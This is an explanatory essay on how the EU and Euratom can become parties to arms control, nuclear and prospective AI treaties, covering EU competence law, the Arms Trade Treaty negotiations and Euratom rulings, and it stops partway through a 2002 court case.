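# Regional organizations as parties to arms control and AI treaties

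## What a regional organization needs in order to join a treaty

A regional organization is a body set up by the states of one region, which have transferred some of their powers to it. The European Union (EU) is the most developed example. It has concluded more than 1,000 agreements with other countries and international organizations, most commonly on trade, association and cooperation, according to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*. In arms control, by contrast, the United Nations' 2003 handbook on the final clauses of treaties lists the chemical weapons convention of 1992 and the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 among the treaties open to "all States", a phrase that excludes organizations.

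There are exceptions. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a party to agreements under which international inspectors check nuclear material. In May 2026 the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence without its member states. An AI verification treaty, under which an international body would check that parties keep to agreed limits on AI, has only been proposed so far. Anyone drafting one would have to decide whether the EU could be a party in its own right.

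An organization can join a treaty if it meets three conditions. It needs legal personality, which means that it can hold rights and duties separate from those of its members. It needs competence, the legal power to act on the treaty's subject, which can come only from its own founding treaty. And the treaty it wants to join must have a participation clause, the article on who may become a party, that admits organizations of its kind. An organization can't meet this last condition alone, because the other parties have to accept the clause.

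### The EU, Euratom and the Council of Europe

The EU has 27 member states and rests on two founding treaties of equal legal value, the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the EU replaced and succeeded the European Community, so older judgments refer to "the Community".

Euratom, which dates from 1957, is run by the EU's institutions but remains a separate legal person with its own treaty and its own power to conclude nuclear agreements. Britain's departure showed that the two are separate, as the negotiating mandate in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)218* (2017) explicitly covered withdrawal from Euratom as well as from the EU.

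The Council of Europe is a separate organization from the EU, and is older and larger, with 46 member states. It is based in Strasbourg and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It is also separate from the Council of the EU, in which ministers of the EU's member governments take decisions. When the EU ratified the AI convention, it therefore joined a treaty that another organization had drawn up.

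### Legal personality

Under international law, an organization's own rules largely determine which treaties it can make. Governments wrote this principle into Article 6 of a convention adopted in Vienna in 1986, a companion to the better-known 1969 convention on treaties between states. A country that wants to know which treaties the EU can sign therefore has to look at EU law.

The 1986 convention is not in force because it needs 35 states, and organizations do not count towards that number. The status list in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) has 44 parties, made up of 32 states and 12 organizations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. The Dutch government's treaty database also records Portugal's accession in 2021 (Verdragenbank, *Vienna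 Convention on the law of treaties between States and International Organizations*), which brings the total to 33 states. The EU appears on neither list, even as a signatory. This probably matters less than it seems to, since the United Nations handbook describes the convention as essentially a codification of what organizations were already doing.

### Competence and the ERTA judgment

The EU has only the powers that its member states have conferred on it. *Part One Principles* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines the categories these powers fall into. Where the EU has exclusive competence, only the EU may pass binding laws, unless it empowers member states to do so or they are carrying out EU acts. These areas are the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries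 policy, and trade policy. Where competence is shared, both the EU and its member states may legislate, but member states may do so only to the extent that the EU has not. Shared areas include the internal market, transport, energy and the environment. In research and technological development, the EU may run programmes, but this does not prevent member states from acting. The common foreign and security policy, the part of the EU's external action that covers security and defence, is in neither list, and the treaty deals with it in a separate paragraph.

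These categories mostly concern lawmaking inside the EU. In the Community's first years, it was much less clear when it could also make treaties, because its founding treaty expressly gave it that power for only a few subjects, such as tariffs and trade. The Court of Justice (1971) settled the question in Case 22/70, which concerned how long lorry drivers may work and is known as ERTA, after the European Road Transport Agreement.

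In 1962 five of the six member states had signed a European agreement on the work of crews in international road transport, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect. Talks on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969, during those talks, the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest periods. A year later the Council decided that the six states would finish the talks and become parties themselves. The Commission, the Community's executive, asked the Court to annul that decision.

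The Council argued that a power to make internal rules does not include a power to make treaties, and that nothing in the founding treaty expressly allowed the Community to conclude transport agreements. The Commission answered that the two powers go together. It also had the practical worry that if the states bound themselves to outsiders on the same subject, the Community could not later change its regulation without the agreement of all of them.

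The judges agreed with the Commission on the law. They reasoned that legal personality gave the Community the capacity to make agreements over the whole field of its treaty's objectives, but that it also needed authority to conclude any particular agreement. The treaty could grant that authority expressly, but it could equally come from other treaty provisions or from measures the institutions had adopted under them, such as the 1969 regulation. The judges also held that once the Community lays down common rules, member states may no longer take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules, "acting individually or even collectively". The same regulation that gave the Community its treaty power therefore took that power away from the states.

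The Commission still lost the case. The talks had begun before the regulation existed, and the judges accepted that telling the other countries about a new division of powers so late might have wrecked the talks. The Commission had also never formally proposed that the Community negotiate. The six states could therefore go ahead, but the Court regarded them as acting "in the interest and on behalf of the Community".

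*Trespassing on Sacred Ground* (2001), an article on the Community's implied powers, argued that scholars had treated the judgment with too much reverence and that its correct reading was still in doubt thirty years later. It also noted that the Advocate-General, who advises the Court, had thought the transport provision too vague to contain a treaty-making power.

Since 2009 the founding treaties have contained the rule in writing, split between two articles. Article 216 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) concerns whether the EU may conclude an agreement at all. It may do so where the founding treaties provide for it, where a binding EU act provides for it, where the agreement is necessary to achieve an objective of the treaties within the EU's policies, or where the agreement is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope.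 Article 3(2) concerns whether the EU alone may do so, and its grounds are narrower:

- a legislative act of the EU provides for the agreement;
- the EU needs the agreement in order to exercise an internal power;
- the agreement may affect common rules or alter their scope.

The last of these, the ERTA rule, appears in both Article 216 and Article 3(2), so the EU can conclude a treaty that may affect common EU rules, but its member states cannot. An agreement that merely serves one of the EU's objectives can fall within Article 216 but outside Article 3(2), in which case the EU's power to conclude it is not exclusive.

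Article 216 also makes the EU's agreements binding on its member states, whether or not they are parties themselves. Not all states have accepted that an organization can commit its members this way. When Bulgaria acceded to the 1986 Vienna Convention in 1988, long before it joined the EU, it declared that an organization's treaty could create obligations for member states only if they had consented in advance in each case.

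### An example: books for blind readers

The Marrakesh Treaty requires its parties to make a copyright exception that lets non-profit bodies copy books into formats accessible to blind people and send the copies abroad. A 2001 EU directive already let each member state choose whether to have an exception for disabled people. The question was whether the states could still join the treaty themselves.

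In *Opinion Marrakesh Treaty* (2017), the CJEU decided that EU member states could not join the treaty on their own. Several governments had argued that a state could carry out the treaty without breaching the EU's copyright directive. The Court held that this was irrelevant, because states may not take on their own commitments in an area that common EU rules already cover to a large extent, even if the commitments and the rules cannot conflict. It also did not matter that the directive had harmonised copyright only in part. The Commission had also argued that the treaty belonged to trade policy because copies would cross borders. The Court rejected this argument because the treaty's purpose was to help blind readers, not to promote trade.

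This test favors the EU, but it has limits. Because the EU has only the powers conferred on it, the Court requires a detailed comparison of the treaty with existing EU law, including how both are likely to develop. Under *Protocol (No 25) on the Exercise of Shared Competence*, when the EU acts in a shared area, its competence extends only to the elements the act governs, not to the whole area. By its wording, the protocol applies to the general definition of shared competence and not to Article 3(2), so it does not displace the ERTA rule. But "to a large extent" is a matter of degree, and how it applies to a new subject will be open to argument.

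### How the EU concludes a treaty

Article 218 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets out the procedure. The Commission recommends opening negotiations, unless the agreement is exclusively or principally about foreign and security policy, in which case the High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief) does. The Council then authorises the talks and names a negotiator, usually the Commission. It may also give the negotiator directives and appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult. The European Parliament has a right to full and immediate information throughout the negotiation.

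Once there is a text, the Council decides whether the EU should sign it and whether to apply it provisionally. Signing does not yet commit the EU to the whole treaty. For the Marrakesh Treaty, the Council of the EU (2014) authorised signature on 14 April 2014 "subject to its conclusion", and the EU signed on 30 April.

The Parliament must then consent to association agreements and to agreements that set up an institutional framework for cooperation, have important consequences for the EU budget, or cover fields in which it legislates jointly with the Council under the ordinary procedure. For most other agreements, the Council only has to consult it. Neither requirement applies to agreements that relate exclusively to the common foreign and security policy.

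The last internal step is conclusion, the EU's equivalent of ratification, which is also a Council decision. The Council votes by qualified majority at every stage by default, but it must be unanimous if the agreement covers a field in which adopting EU laws requires unanimity. Before the Council concludes the agreement, any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court whether it is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU's members revise the founding treaties.

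This process can take years. The Commission proposed concluding the Marrakesh Treaty in October 2014 and referred the question to the Court in August 2015. The Court answered in February 2017, and the Council adopted its decision on 15 February 2018, according to the European Parliament's *Marrakesh Treaty to facilitate access to published works* (2018). The EU ratified the treaty on 1 October 2018, according to Agence Europe's *EU ratifies Marrakesh Treaty* (2018), nearly four and a half years after signing it.

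Article 218 also applies after ratification. The Council sets the EU's position whenever a body created by the treaty is about to take decisions with legal effect. It can also let the negotiator approve certain later changes to the treaty without repeating the full procedure, which would be useful if the treaty's technical limits need regular updating.

### Getting in, alone or with the member states

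The treaty must also be open to organizations. Many trade, fisheries and environmental treaties admit a "regional economic integration organization" through what lawyers call an REIO clause, or an RIO clause if the word "economic" is omitted. Under the United Nations handbook's definition, the states of a region must have grouped together for common purposes and transferred powers relating to those purposes to the organization. An organization that lacks such powers can be refused. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official records of many treaties, refused to let the Gulf Cooperation Council join the 1994 convention on desertification because it lacked the necessary characteristics and powers.

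If a treaty admits only states, the EU's members may have to act for it, as they did in ERTA. *Trespassing on Sacred Ground* quotes an Advocate-General who argued in a later case that resistance from other countries cannot return the Community's powers to its members, but that the Community can authorise them to act on its behalf within guidelines it sets.

If the clause admits the EU, its member states may or may not join as well. A treaty is a mixed agreement if both the organization and some or all of its members are parties. EUR-Lex's *International agreements*, a page of the EU's official law database, associates mixed agreements with areas of shared competence and EU-only agreements with areas where the EU can act alone. Article 216, however, does not make exclusive competence a condition for the EU to conclude an agreement.

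Other parties to a mixed agreement need to know whether to deal with the organization or its member states on each point, without having to work it out from EU case law. Many treaties therefore call for a declaration of competence, in which the organization states which matters fall within its powers. Under the 1995 agreement on fish stocks that straddle national waters, an organization with power over everything in the treaty must declare this and state that its members will therefore not become parties, except in respect of territories for which the organization has no responsibility.

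There are three views on who should join a treaty that limits weapons or AI. The first is that only states should join, because they hold the powers over defence that such a treaty would affect. The second is that the EU and its member states should join together in a mixed agreement, each responsible for what falls within its own competence. The third is that the EU should join alone and bind its members through EU law, as it did with the AI convention.

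## The view that only states should be parties

Arms control treaties limit what armed forces own and do, and states command those forces. The EU has no army, no weapons and no territory apart from that of its members. It doesn't sell arms either, as *The European Union and the Arms Trade Treaty* (Romanyshyn, 2013) points out, although its member states accounted for a third of world arms exports between 2006 and 2010. If the EU promised to destroy weapons or refuse a sale, national governments would have to keep the promise, so other countries might reasonably prefer to get it directly from those governments.

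States also accept limits because other states accept the same ones. Under the chemical weapons convention, each party must declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has and let inspectors onto its territory. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, each party must run a national system of export controls and report every year on its exports and imports. The EU could perform only some of these duties, and the list would change whenever it passed a new law, so any declaration of competence could soon be out of date.

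A bloc might also count twice in negotiations, because an organization and its members can both argue a matter even where voting rules stop them from both voting on it. When the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty opened in March 2013, seven EU member states spoke, and Romanyshyn found that their statements largely repeated the EU's own. Europe already makes up 34% of the treaty's parties but only 22% of the world's states, according to *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026).

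### The nuclear and chemical treaties

The main treaties on weapons of mass destruction follow the states-only view. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 opens by defining its parties as "The States concluding this Treaty" (UN disarmament office, UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It is open to all states for signature and has no clause allowing organizations to join, although it lets states make their inspection agreements jointly.

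The EU would also be hard to place in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states, which tested a device before 1967, and all others, which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. France is in the first group and the other 26 EU members are in the second, so the EU as a whole fits neither.

The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did consider groups of states. For about three years in the 1960s, the main obstacle to a treaty was a plan for a nuclear force that the United States and its NATO allies would run together. The Soviet Union objected that this would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. An American draft of August 1965 would have banned transfers only to the "national control" of a non-nuclear country, which seemed to allow control by a group. The final text bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever".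 The treaty therefore forbids transferring nuclear weapons to an organization, even though an organization cannot be a party to it.

The chemical weapons convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty are also open only to states, and other provisions in both treaties depend on this. Every party to the chemical convention is automatically a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, and each member has one vote in the OPCW's conference. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until the 44 states it names have ratified it, and an organization's ratification could not replace any of theirs.

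More recent practice is similar. The draft rules for the first meeting of parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons let regional organizations attend as observers if their purposes and activities are consistent with the treaty's (UNODA, 2022).

The EU nevertheless does a lot to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has funded OPCW projects since 2004 through decisions under the common foreign and security policy, and its governments agree on joint statements for OPCW meetings. EU law requires a licence to export many of the chemicals listed in the convention from the EU. Since 2018 the EU has been able to freeze the assets of people it holds responsible for using chemical weapons. All 27 member states are parties, so the EU can support the convention without a seat of its own. It has no stockpile to declare, and it's hard to see what its signature would add on the convention's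 central duties.

Export licences are different, because EU law already covers some of what the convention requires of states. It covered much more of what the Arms Trade Treaty required.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and EU law

The treaty covers eight categories of weapon, from small arms to warships. Before allowing an export, a party must assess whether the buyer could use the weapons to commit serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, among other dangers. It must refuse the export if the risk is "overriding". Seven governments, including Britain and Finland, sponsored the UN resolution that started the process in 2006. All 27 EU members at the time sent the UN their views on the future treaty, and the EU sent its own.

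Much of this, though not all, was foreign policy. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision authorising the Member States to negotiate* (2012) argued that export and import licences belong to trade policy, an area of exclusive EU competence, even when a government uses them to protect national security. The Commission also relied on the ERTA rule, because the treaty might affect common rules the EU had already adopted on firearms, explosives, defence equipment and goods with both civilian and military uses.

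The Arms Trade Treaty could have conflicted with a 2009 EU directive that had made it easier to move military equipment between member states. Depauw (2012), in *The European Union's Involvement in Negotiating an Arms Trade Treaty*, explained that the directive favoured general and global licences over individual ones. If the treaty had required a separate licence for every transfer, member states could not have applied it to trade among themselves without breaking EU law.

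The member states therefore had no power to negotiate these parts by themselves, and the EU had no vote at the conference. According to Romanyshyn, the Commission asked to take part only months before the talks and did not have enough time to prepare. In May 2012 it proposed that the Council "exceptionally" authorise the member states to negotiate on matters of exclusive competence, under instructions in an annex. Most of the instructions protected existing EU law, and the last required the treaty to contain provisions "enabling the European Union to become a Party".

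The governments' arms export experts agreed on a draft on 15 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the Member States to negotiate* (2012), a note that stayed classified until September. Depauw reports that the Council then adopted the authorisation.

The member states went to New York with binding instructions on trade and the internal market, but none on foreign and security policy. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, had drafted a second decision that would have bound the governments on those questions too, but they could not agree on it and adopted non-binding conclusions instead. Depauw found that smaller countries regretted this, because acting through the EU gives them more influence, while larger ones wanted room to manoeuvre. The outcome supports the states-only view to some extent, because the EU's members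 preferred to act as states on the questions closest to defence.

### China's refusal

The conference ran from 2 to 27 July 2012 and worked by consensus, so a single state could block the text. The EU's request for a participation clause was new to most delegations. Romanyshyn found no such request in the EU's statements during the preparatory meetings of 2010 to 2012, and it first appeared at the July conference. States from the East African Community and from ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc, also wanted such a clause.

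China rejected the clause. Romanyshyn wrote that Chinese diplomats were using the clause to press the EU to lift the arms embargo it had imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. He based this on an interview with an official of the EU's diplomatic service, who had an interest in blaming China.

Two people who were at the conference independently reported China's demand. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist close to the campaign for the treaty, wrote in *Finding Beauty in the Ugly End to the Arms Trade Treaty Conference* (Global Policy) that on the last day the Chinese delegate told the room he had "no room for flexibility" unless the EU lifted the embargo by the end of the day. The Heritage Foundation (2013), an American think tank that opposed the treaty, quoted the delegate at greater length, including the remark that "bilateral relations will affect multilateral relations".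 The wording differs, but a supporter and an opponent of the treaty agree on what China wanted. Depauw gives the same account but took it from Bolton, so it is not further evidence.

The July conference failed for other reasons too. The United States asked for more time, Russia, Cuba and North Korea joined the request, and several working groups reported that they had not reached agreement. The governments tried again in March 2013, and this time the Council authorised the Commission itself to negotiate on matters of exclusive competence, which Romanyshyn says caused confusion and frustrated some member governments. Germany asked on the EU's behalf for the right to sign, according to The Daily Signal, then Heritage's news site. China replied that it would gladly admit other regional groups, but not the EU. If the report is accurate, China did not object in principle to organizations being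 parties.

Britain's position was closer to the states-only view. Britain, then an EU member, had championed the treaty since 2005, but it was the only member state that neither endorsed the clause nor aligned its statement with the EU's. Romanyshyn links this to British doubts about whether EU diplomats should speak for member states at all, and to Britain's wish to keep its freedom of action as a permanent member of the Security Council.

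Romanyshyn also suggests that the clause failed partly because the Commission, which was responsible for it, joined the talks too late to build support. This is plausible for July 2012 but explains less about March 2013, when China had known of the request for eight months and still refused. Earlier lobbying might have won the EU more allies, but under a consensus rule they could not have outvoted China.

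Consensus failed anyway. The conference's president, Peter Woolcott, records in *Arms Trade Treaty* that Iran, North Korea and Syria objected on the final evening. Supporters took his text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The EU had lost its clause to China, which abstained in that vote and had no veto in the Assembly.

### Ratifying for the EU

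Article 21 of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) opens the treaty to "all States". The preamble mentions regional organizations only as bodies that can help parties carry it out "upon request".

The EU could not join the treaty, and its member states could join but lacked power over the parts within the EU's exclusive competence. The Council of the European Union resolved this with *Council Decision 2013/269/CFSP of 27 May 2013 authorising Member States to sign* (2013), which empowered the member states to sign the treaty. It adopted the decision a week before the treaty opened for signature.

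Ratification needed a second decision and the European Parliament's consent. The European Parliament's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014) records that the trade committee unanimously recommended consent despite what it saw as loopholes. The committee hoped that quick ratification by every member state would influence countries such as the United States. The full Parliament consented on 5 February 2014, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council authorises member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty* (2014).

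The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 March 2014 authorising Member States to ratify* (2014) allows member states to ratify the treaty "in the interests of the Union" on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. The decision rests on the EU's powers over trade and the internal market, not on the common foreign and security policy. As in the ERTA case, the states acted on the organization's behalf, but here the EU gave its permission in advance and in writing.

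### Whether authorisation was as good as membership

The EU did well on the treaty's content without a seat. Romanyshyn found that nearly all the criteria in the EU's own code on arms exports reached the final text. The EU had also spent more than €2.3 million promoting the treaty, including on 13 regional seminars, and in December 2013 it set up a programme to help other countries apply it. All its member states have since ratified. The nine months between the treaty's opening and the authorisation to ratify did not result from excluding the EU, since the EU would have needed the Parliament's consent to become a party itself.

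The protection for EU law is less certain. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States to ratify* (2013) acknowledged that this protection mattered more because the treaty had no participation clause. The Commission had checked the text and found it compatible with EU rules, and it thought Article 26 could deal with any remaining problem. That article preserves parties' duties under other international agreements, but only "where those obligations are consistent with this Treaty". It would therefore not protect an EU rule that conflicted with the treaty, and the EU has no standing under the treaty to argue that a rule is consistent with it.

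The EU also has no vote on how the treaty develops. The ATT's Conference of States Parties reviews the treaty, considers questions of interpretation and can amend it. Under its *Rules of Procedure* (2015), only states that have ratified are full participants, and states that have signed but not ratified take no part in decisions. The ATT Secretariat's *List of Participants* (2026) for the August meeting still lists regional organizations separately from the parties. On matters within its exclusive competence, the EU has to agree a position internally and rely on its member states to defend it.

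Without a vote of its own, the EU loses little voting power, because its members have 27 votes. It may lose more in influence. An EU diplomat told Romanyshyn that other delegations knew the EU had no vote, so "it doesn't cost anything to listen to you". The arrangement also depends on every member state choosing to join, because the Council's decision allowed them to ratify but did not require them to.

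The EU could still become a party if the treaty were amended. Parties have been able to propose amendments since December 2020, six years after the treaty entered into force, and the conference considers them every three years. Parties must first seek consensus, but if that fails, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt an amendment. The ATT Secretariat (2026) counted 91 parties at the August meeting. If all had voted, 69 votes would have been enough. China joined the treaty in 2020, so it could vote against the EU's admission but could not block it alone. The amendment would take effect only after a majority of all parties, now 60 of 118, had accepted it, and it would apply only to those that had accepted it, so some parties might recognise the EU as a fellow party while others did not.

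### Talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Only states can join the convention, and its protocols bind only those members that accept them. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore exclude the EU unless governments also changed the convention's membership rules.

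The mandate that governments gave their expert group in 2023 does not provide for any party other than a state. The group is to produce elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result should be a treaty at all. Some governments would prefer separate negotiations through the General Assembly, and a treaty negotiated there could have its own participation clause. The expert group, however, must work by consensus, as the arms trade conferences did, so one government could again keep the EU out.

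## Euratom's power to conclude nuclear agreements

Euratom has joined treaties that affect security in its own name, which the EU could not do with the Arms Trade Treaty. It is a party to the 1973 safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to several conventions that governments negotiated through the IAEA. Two of these conventions, one on protecting nuclear material against theft and sabotage and the other on the safety of nuclear power plants, led to court rulings on how far Euratom's powers extend. Euratom's legal position was stronger than the EU's from the start because its founding treaty gave it the task of supervising nuclear material and an express power to make agreements.

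### The duty to prevent diversion

Six states signed the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (reproduced by CVCE) in Rome on 25 March 1957. Article 2(e) requires Euratom to ensure, "by appropriate supervision", that nobody diverts nuclear materials from their intended purposes. Euratom checks materials against the use their owner or operator has declared. The treaty therefore does not itself forbid making nuclear weapons, and France could build a bomb while belonging to Euratom.

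Articles 77 to 85 cover safeguards, which are the accounting, reporting and inspection measures that guard against the diversion of nuclear material. Under Article 77, the Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert ores, source materials and special fissile materials (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) from their declared uses. As part of its ordinary inspection work, it must also check compliance with any safeguards commitment that Euratom has made to another country or an international organization.

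Operators have to declare the basic technical characteristics of their plants and keep records that let the Commission account for nuclear material. The Commission recruits its own inspectors but must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in that country. The government may send officials with the inspector, as long as the officials do not delay the inspector's work. Inspectors have access at all times to places and data connected with the material and to people who deal with it. If anyone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards.

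The Commission can also penalize companies directly. Penalties range from a warning to removal of the nuclear material, and the Commission can, with the agreement of the government concerned, put a company under outside administration for up to four months. If a member state ignores a directive to end an infringement, the Commission can take it straight to the Court.

Article 84 excludes material meant for defence needs from these powers, but only while it is being specially processed for that purpose, or once it has been processed and is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Euratom's inspectors can therefore inspect civil plutonium in France until France starts processing it for military use.

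The Court of Justice has since placed military activities outside the Euratom Treaty altogether. In 2005 it rejected the Commission's claim that Britain should have supplied data on waste from dismantling a naval training reactor. According to a summary in InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Court compared the treaty with the one establishing the European Economic Community, which the same six states signed on the same day. The Economic Community treaty contains exceptions to protect national defence. The Euratom Treaty contains none, which suggested to the judges that it was never meant to cover military matters. One could equally argue that the lack of exceptions means the treaty covers military activities too.

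### Agreements with other countries

Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) allows Euratom to conclude agreements with other countries, international organizations and foreign nationals "within the limits of its powers and jurisdiction". This treaty-making power is express, whereas the Court had to infer one for the European Economic Community in ERTA. The scope of Euratom's power still depends on what it may do internally.

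The Commission negotiates under directives from the Council and concludes the agreement itself once the Council has approved it by qualified majority. Article 101 gives the European Parliament no role, unlike the EU's own procedure. The Commission can act alone if an agreement fits within the budget and needs no action by the Council, but it must keep the Council informed.

When Canada decided to require stricter safeguards on the nuclear material, equipment and information it sold abroad, it made an interim agreement with Euratom to update their 1959 agreement. The two parties made the interim agreement in letters of 16 January 1978 (Canada and Euratom, 1978).

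Under Article 102, a mixed agreement may not enter into force until every member state that is a party has told the Commission that the agreement applies under its national law. Euratom can't stop a worldwide convention from taking effect between other countries, so in practice Euratom waits until the last of those member states has notified the Commission.

Article 103 of the Euratom Treaty limits the agreements member states can make on their own. A government must send the Commission any draft agreement with an outside party, to the extent that it concerns matters the treaty covers. The Commission has one month to comment on clauses that would impede the treaty's application. If it objects, the government may not conclude the agreement until it has satisfied the objections or complied with a ruling by the Court, which must treat the case as urgent.

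Under Article 105, the Euratom Treaty cannot block an agreement that a state made before 1958, or before it joined, if the Commission learned of it in time. In December 1978 a British member of Parliament asked whether a recent ruling of the Court affected Britain's place in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, the minister John Tomlinson cited Article 105 in answering that it did not. For earlier agreements on nuclear cooperation, Article 106 also requires the member state and the Commission to negotiate together with the other country so that Euratom can take over the rights and duties as far as possible.

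### Ruling 1/78

The ruling that worried the British member of Parliament concerned the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material, which governments had begun negotiating in Vienna in 1977. The draft required parties to guard nuclear materials, facilities and transports, to help each other recover stolen material, and to prosecute or extradite thieves.

On 7 June 1978 Belgium used the Article 103 procedure to ask the European Court of Justice whether it could join the convention if Euratom did not. The Court issued *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), known as Ruling 1/78, on 14 November.

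The Court compared each of Euratom's internal powers with the draft. The comparison was hardest for safeguards. The Court concluded that the treaty's safeguards chapter covers physical protection, even though the chapter does not mention it. It reasoned that someone who steals plutonium diverts it from its intended use, just as an operator who falsifies the records does, and that the treaty's preamble refers to eliminating hazards to the life and health of the public. A narrower reading would have limited safeguards to checking accounts against declared uses and left fences and armed guards to states as police work.

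Euratom also had powers over the supply and ownership of nuclear materials. A Euratom agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for them. The treaty also creates a common market in these materials, and rules on protecting shipments would affect that market. Under Article 86, special fissile material subject to safeguards is Euratom's property, although the companies that hold it are free to use it, so the convention would have regulated how states guard material that Euratom owns.

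From this the Court concluded that member states, acting separately or together, could no longer accept commitments that would restrict how Euratom used these powers. This is close to the ERTA rule, but it rests on powers conferred by the founding treaty rather than, as in ERTA, on a regulation the Community had adopted. The Court also accepted that some of the draft, including the provisions on prosecution and extradition, fell within the states' powers.

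According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007* (2007), member states could therefore take part in the convention only if Euratom was also a party, on the same lines as they were, for matters within its own powers. Some of the commitments also required Euratom and its members to work closely together, both in negotiating the convention and in carrying it out.

The Court then held that Euratom and its members had to tell the other parties only that this division of powers existed. They did not have to specify where it lay, because that was an internal matter and might change over time. This was convenient for Euratom but less helpful to a country trying to find out who had promised to protect a particular shipment.

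Britain's government read the ruling cautiously. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told Parliament that Britain had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear materials on its territory. According to Hansard (1979), he accepted that the Community would have to be associated with its members in any acceptance of the convention, but said the Commission's exact role was still undecided.

### Joining the physical protection convention

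The ruling bound the member states but not the other countries at the talks, which still had to agree to let Euratom join. Fifty states took part in the February 1979 session, and the Commission attended "with a special status". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin* (1979) reported that the talks might finish at the next session if governments could settle the question of the Community's participation.

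The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention* (1979), a report to the Council, describes how negotiators agreed on which organizations could join the convention. The Commission tabled an accession clause at an informal meeting in September, but participants could not agree on the terms. "Extensive bargaining" in October produced a compromise that admitted international organizations as well as "regional organisations of an integration or other nature". To qualify, an organization must consist of sovereign states and have competence to negotiate, conclude and apply agreements on the convention's subject.

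Ruling 1/78 probably helped Euratom get its clause in the convention. Without the clause, all nine Euratom member states would have been legally barred from joining, including France, West Germany and Britain, which had large nuclear industries. Other governments that wanted those countries to join therefore had a reason to accept the clause. In the arms trade talks, the EU gave up this kind of pressure when it authorised its member states to join the treaty without the EU. It's hard to say whether the pressure would have worked on China, which had a grievance of its own.

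The clause also followed the Court's view that outsiders need few details. It requires an organization to list only its member states and the articles that do not apply to it. The Commission's report called this an "essential" requirement for Euratom. Because only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, the negotiators offered arbitration as an alternative way to settle disputes.

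The Council of the European Communities approved the conclusion of the convention in a single sentence in its *Council Decision of 9 June 1980*. The Commission had already warned that Euratom and its member states would have to deposit their instruments of ratification at the same time, because of Article 102 and because their powers complemented each other. The convention entered into force in 1987, but Euratom did not deposit its instrument until September 1991, more than eleven years after the Council's approval. Such a delay would probably be too long for a treaty meant to control fast-moving technology.

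In 2005 the parties amended the convention to cover nuclear facilities as well as material, and added sabotage. The Council approved Euratom's accession to the amended version on 10 July 2007, and the Commission followed in December. Euratom joined because the participation clause gives an organization the rights and duties of a state on matters within its competence. It did so even though the amended text seems to leave an organization little to do, since responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State".

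Euratom's declaration excludes Articles 8 to 13 and most of Article 14, which deal with criminal jurisdiction, extradition and prosecutions. It does not exclude Article 7, under which each party must make nuclear theft a crime in its national law. Euratom has no criminal courts, so presumably its members fulfil this obligation, but other parties cannot learn that from the declaration.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

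Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. It requires each party to regulate its nuclear power plants, assess their safety, prepare for emergencies and report to the other parties. An organization that joins must declare which articles apply to it and "the extent of its competence" in the fields they cover. Euratom therefore had to give more information than before, and its institutions disagreed about what to write.

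In September 1994 the Commission proposed a declaration claiming competence under Articles 1 to 5, 7 and 14 to 19. The Council did not act on it until December 1998, when it approved accession but cut the claim to Article 15, on protecting workers and the public from radiation, and Article 16(2), on informing the public and neighbouring countries about emergencies. The Commission sued the Council in February 1999. Euratom joined the convention the following year with the contested declaration attached.

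In the European Court of Justice case *Commission v Council* (2002), Case C-29/99, the Council argued that member states had kept control over the opening and operation of nuclear plants, and that Euratom's powers covered only the protection of people from radiation. The Commission conceded that Euratom could not regulate the opening and operation of plants, but argued that the risks arising from their operation were still Euratom's concern.

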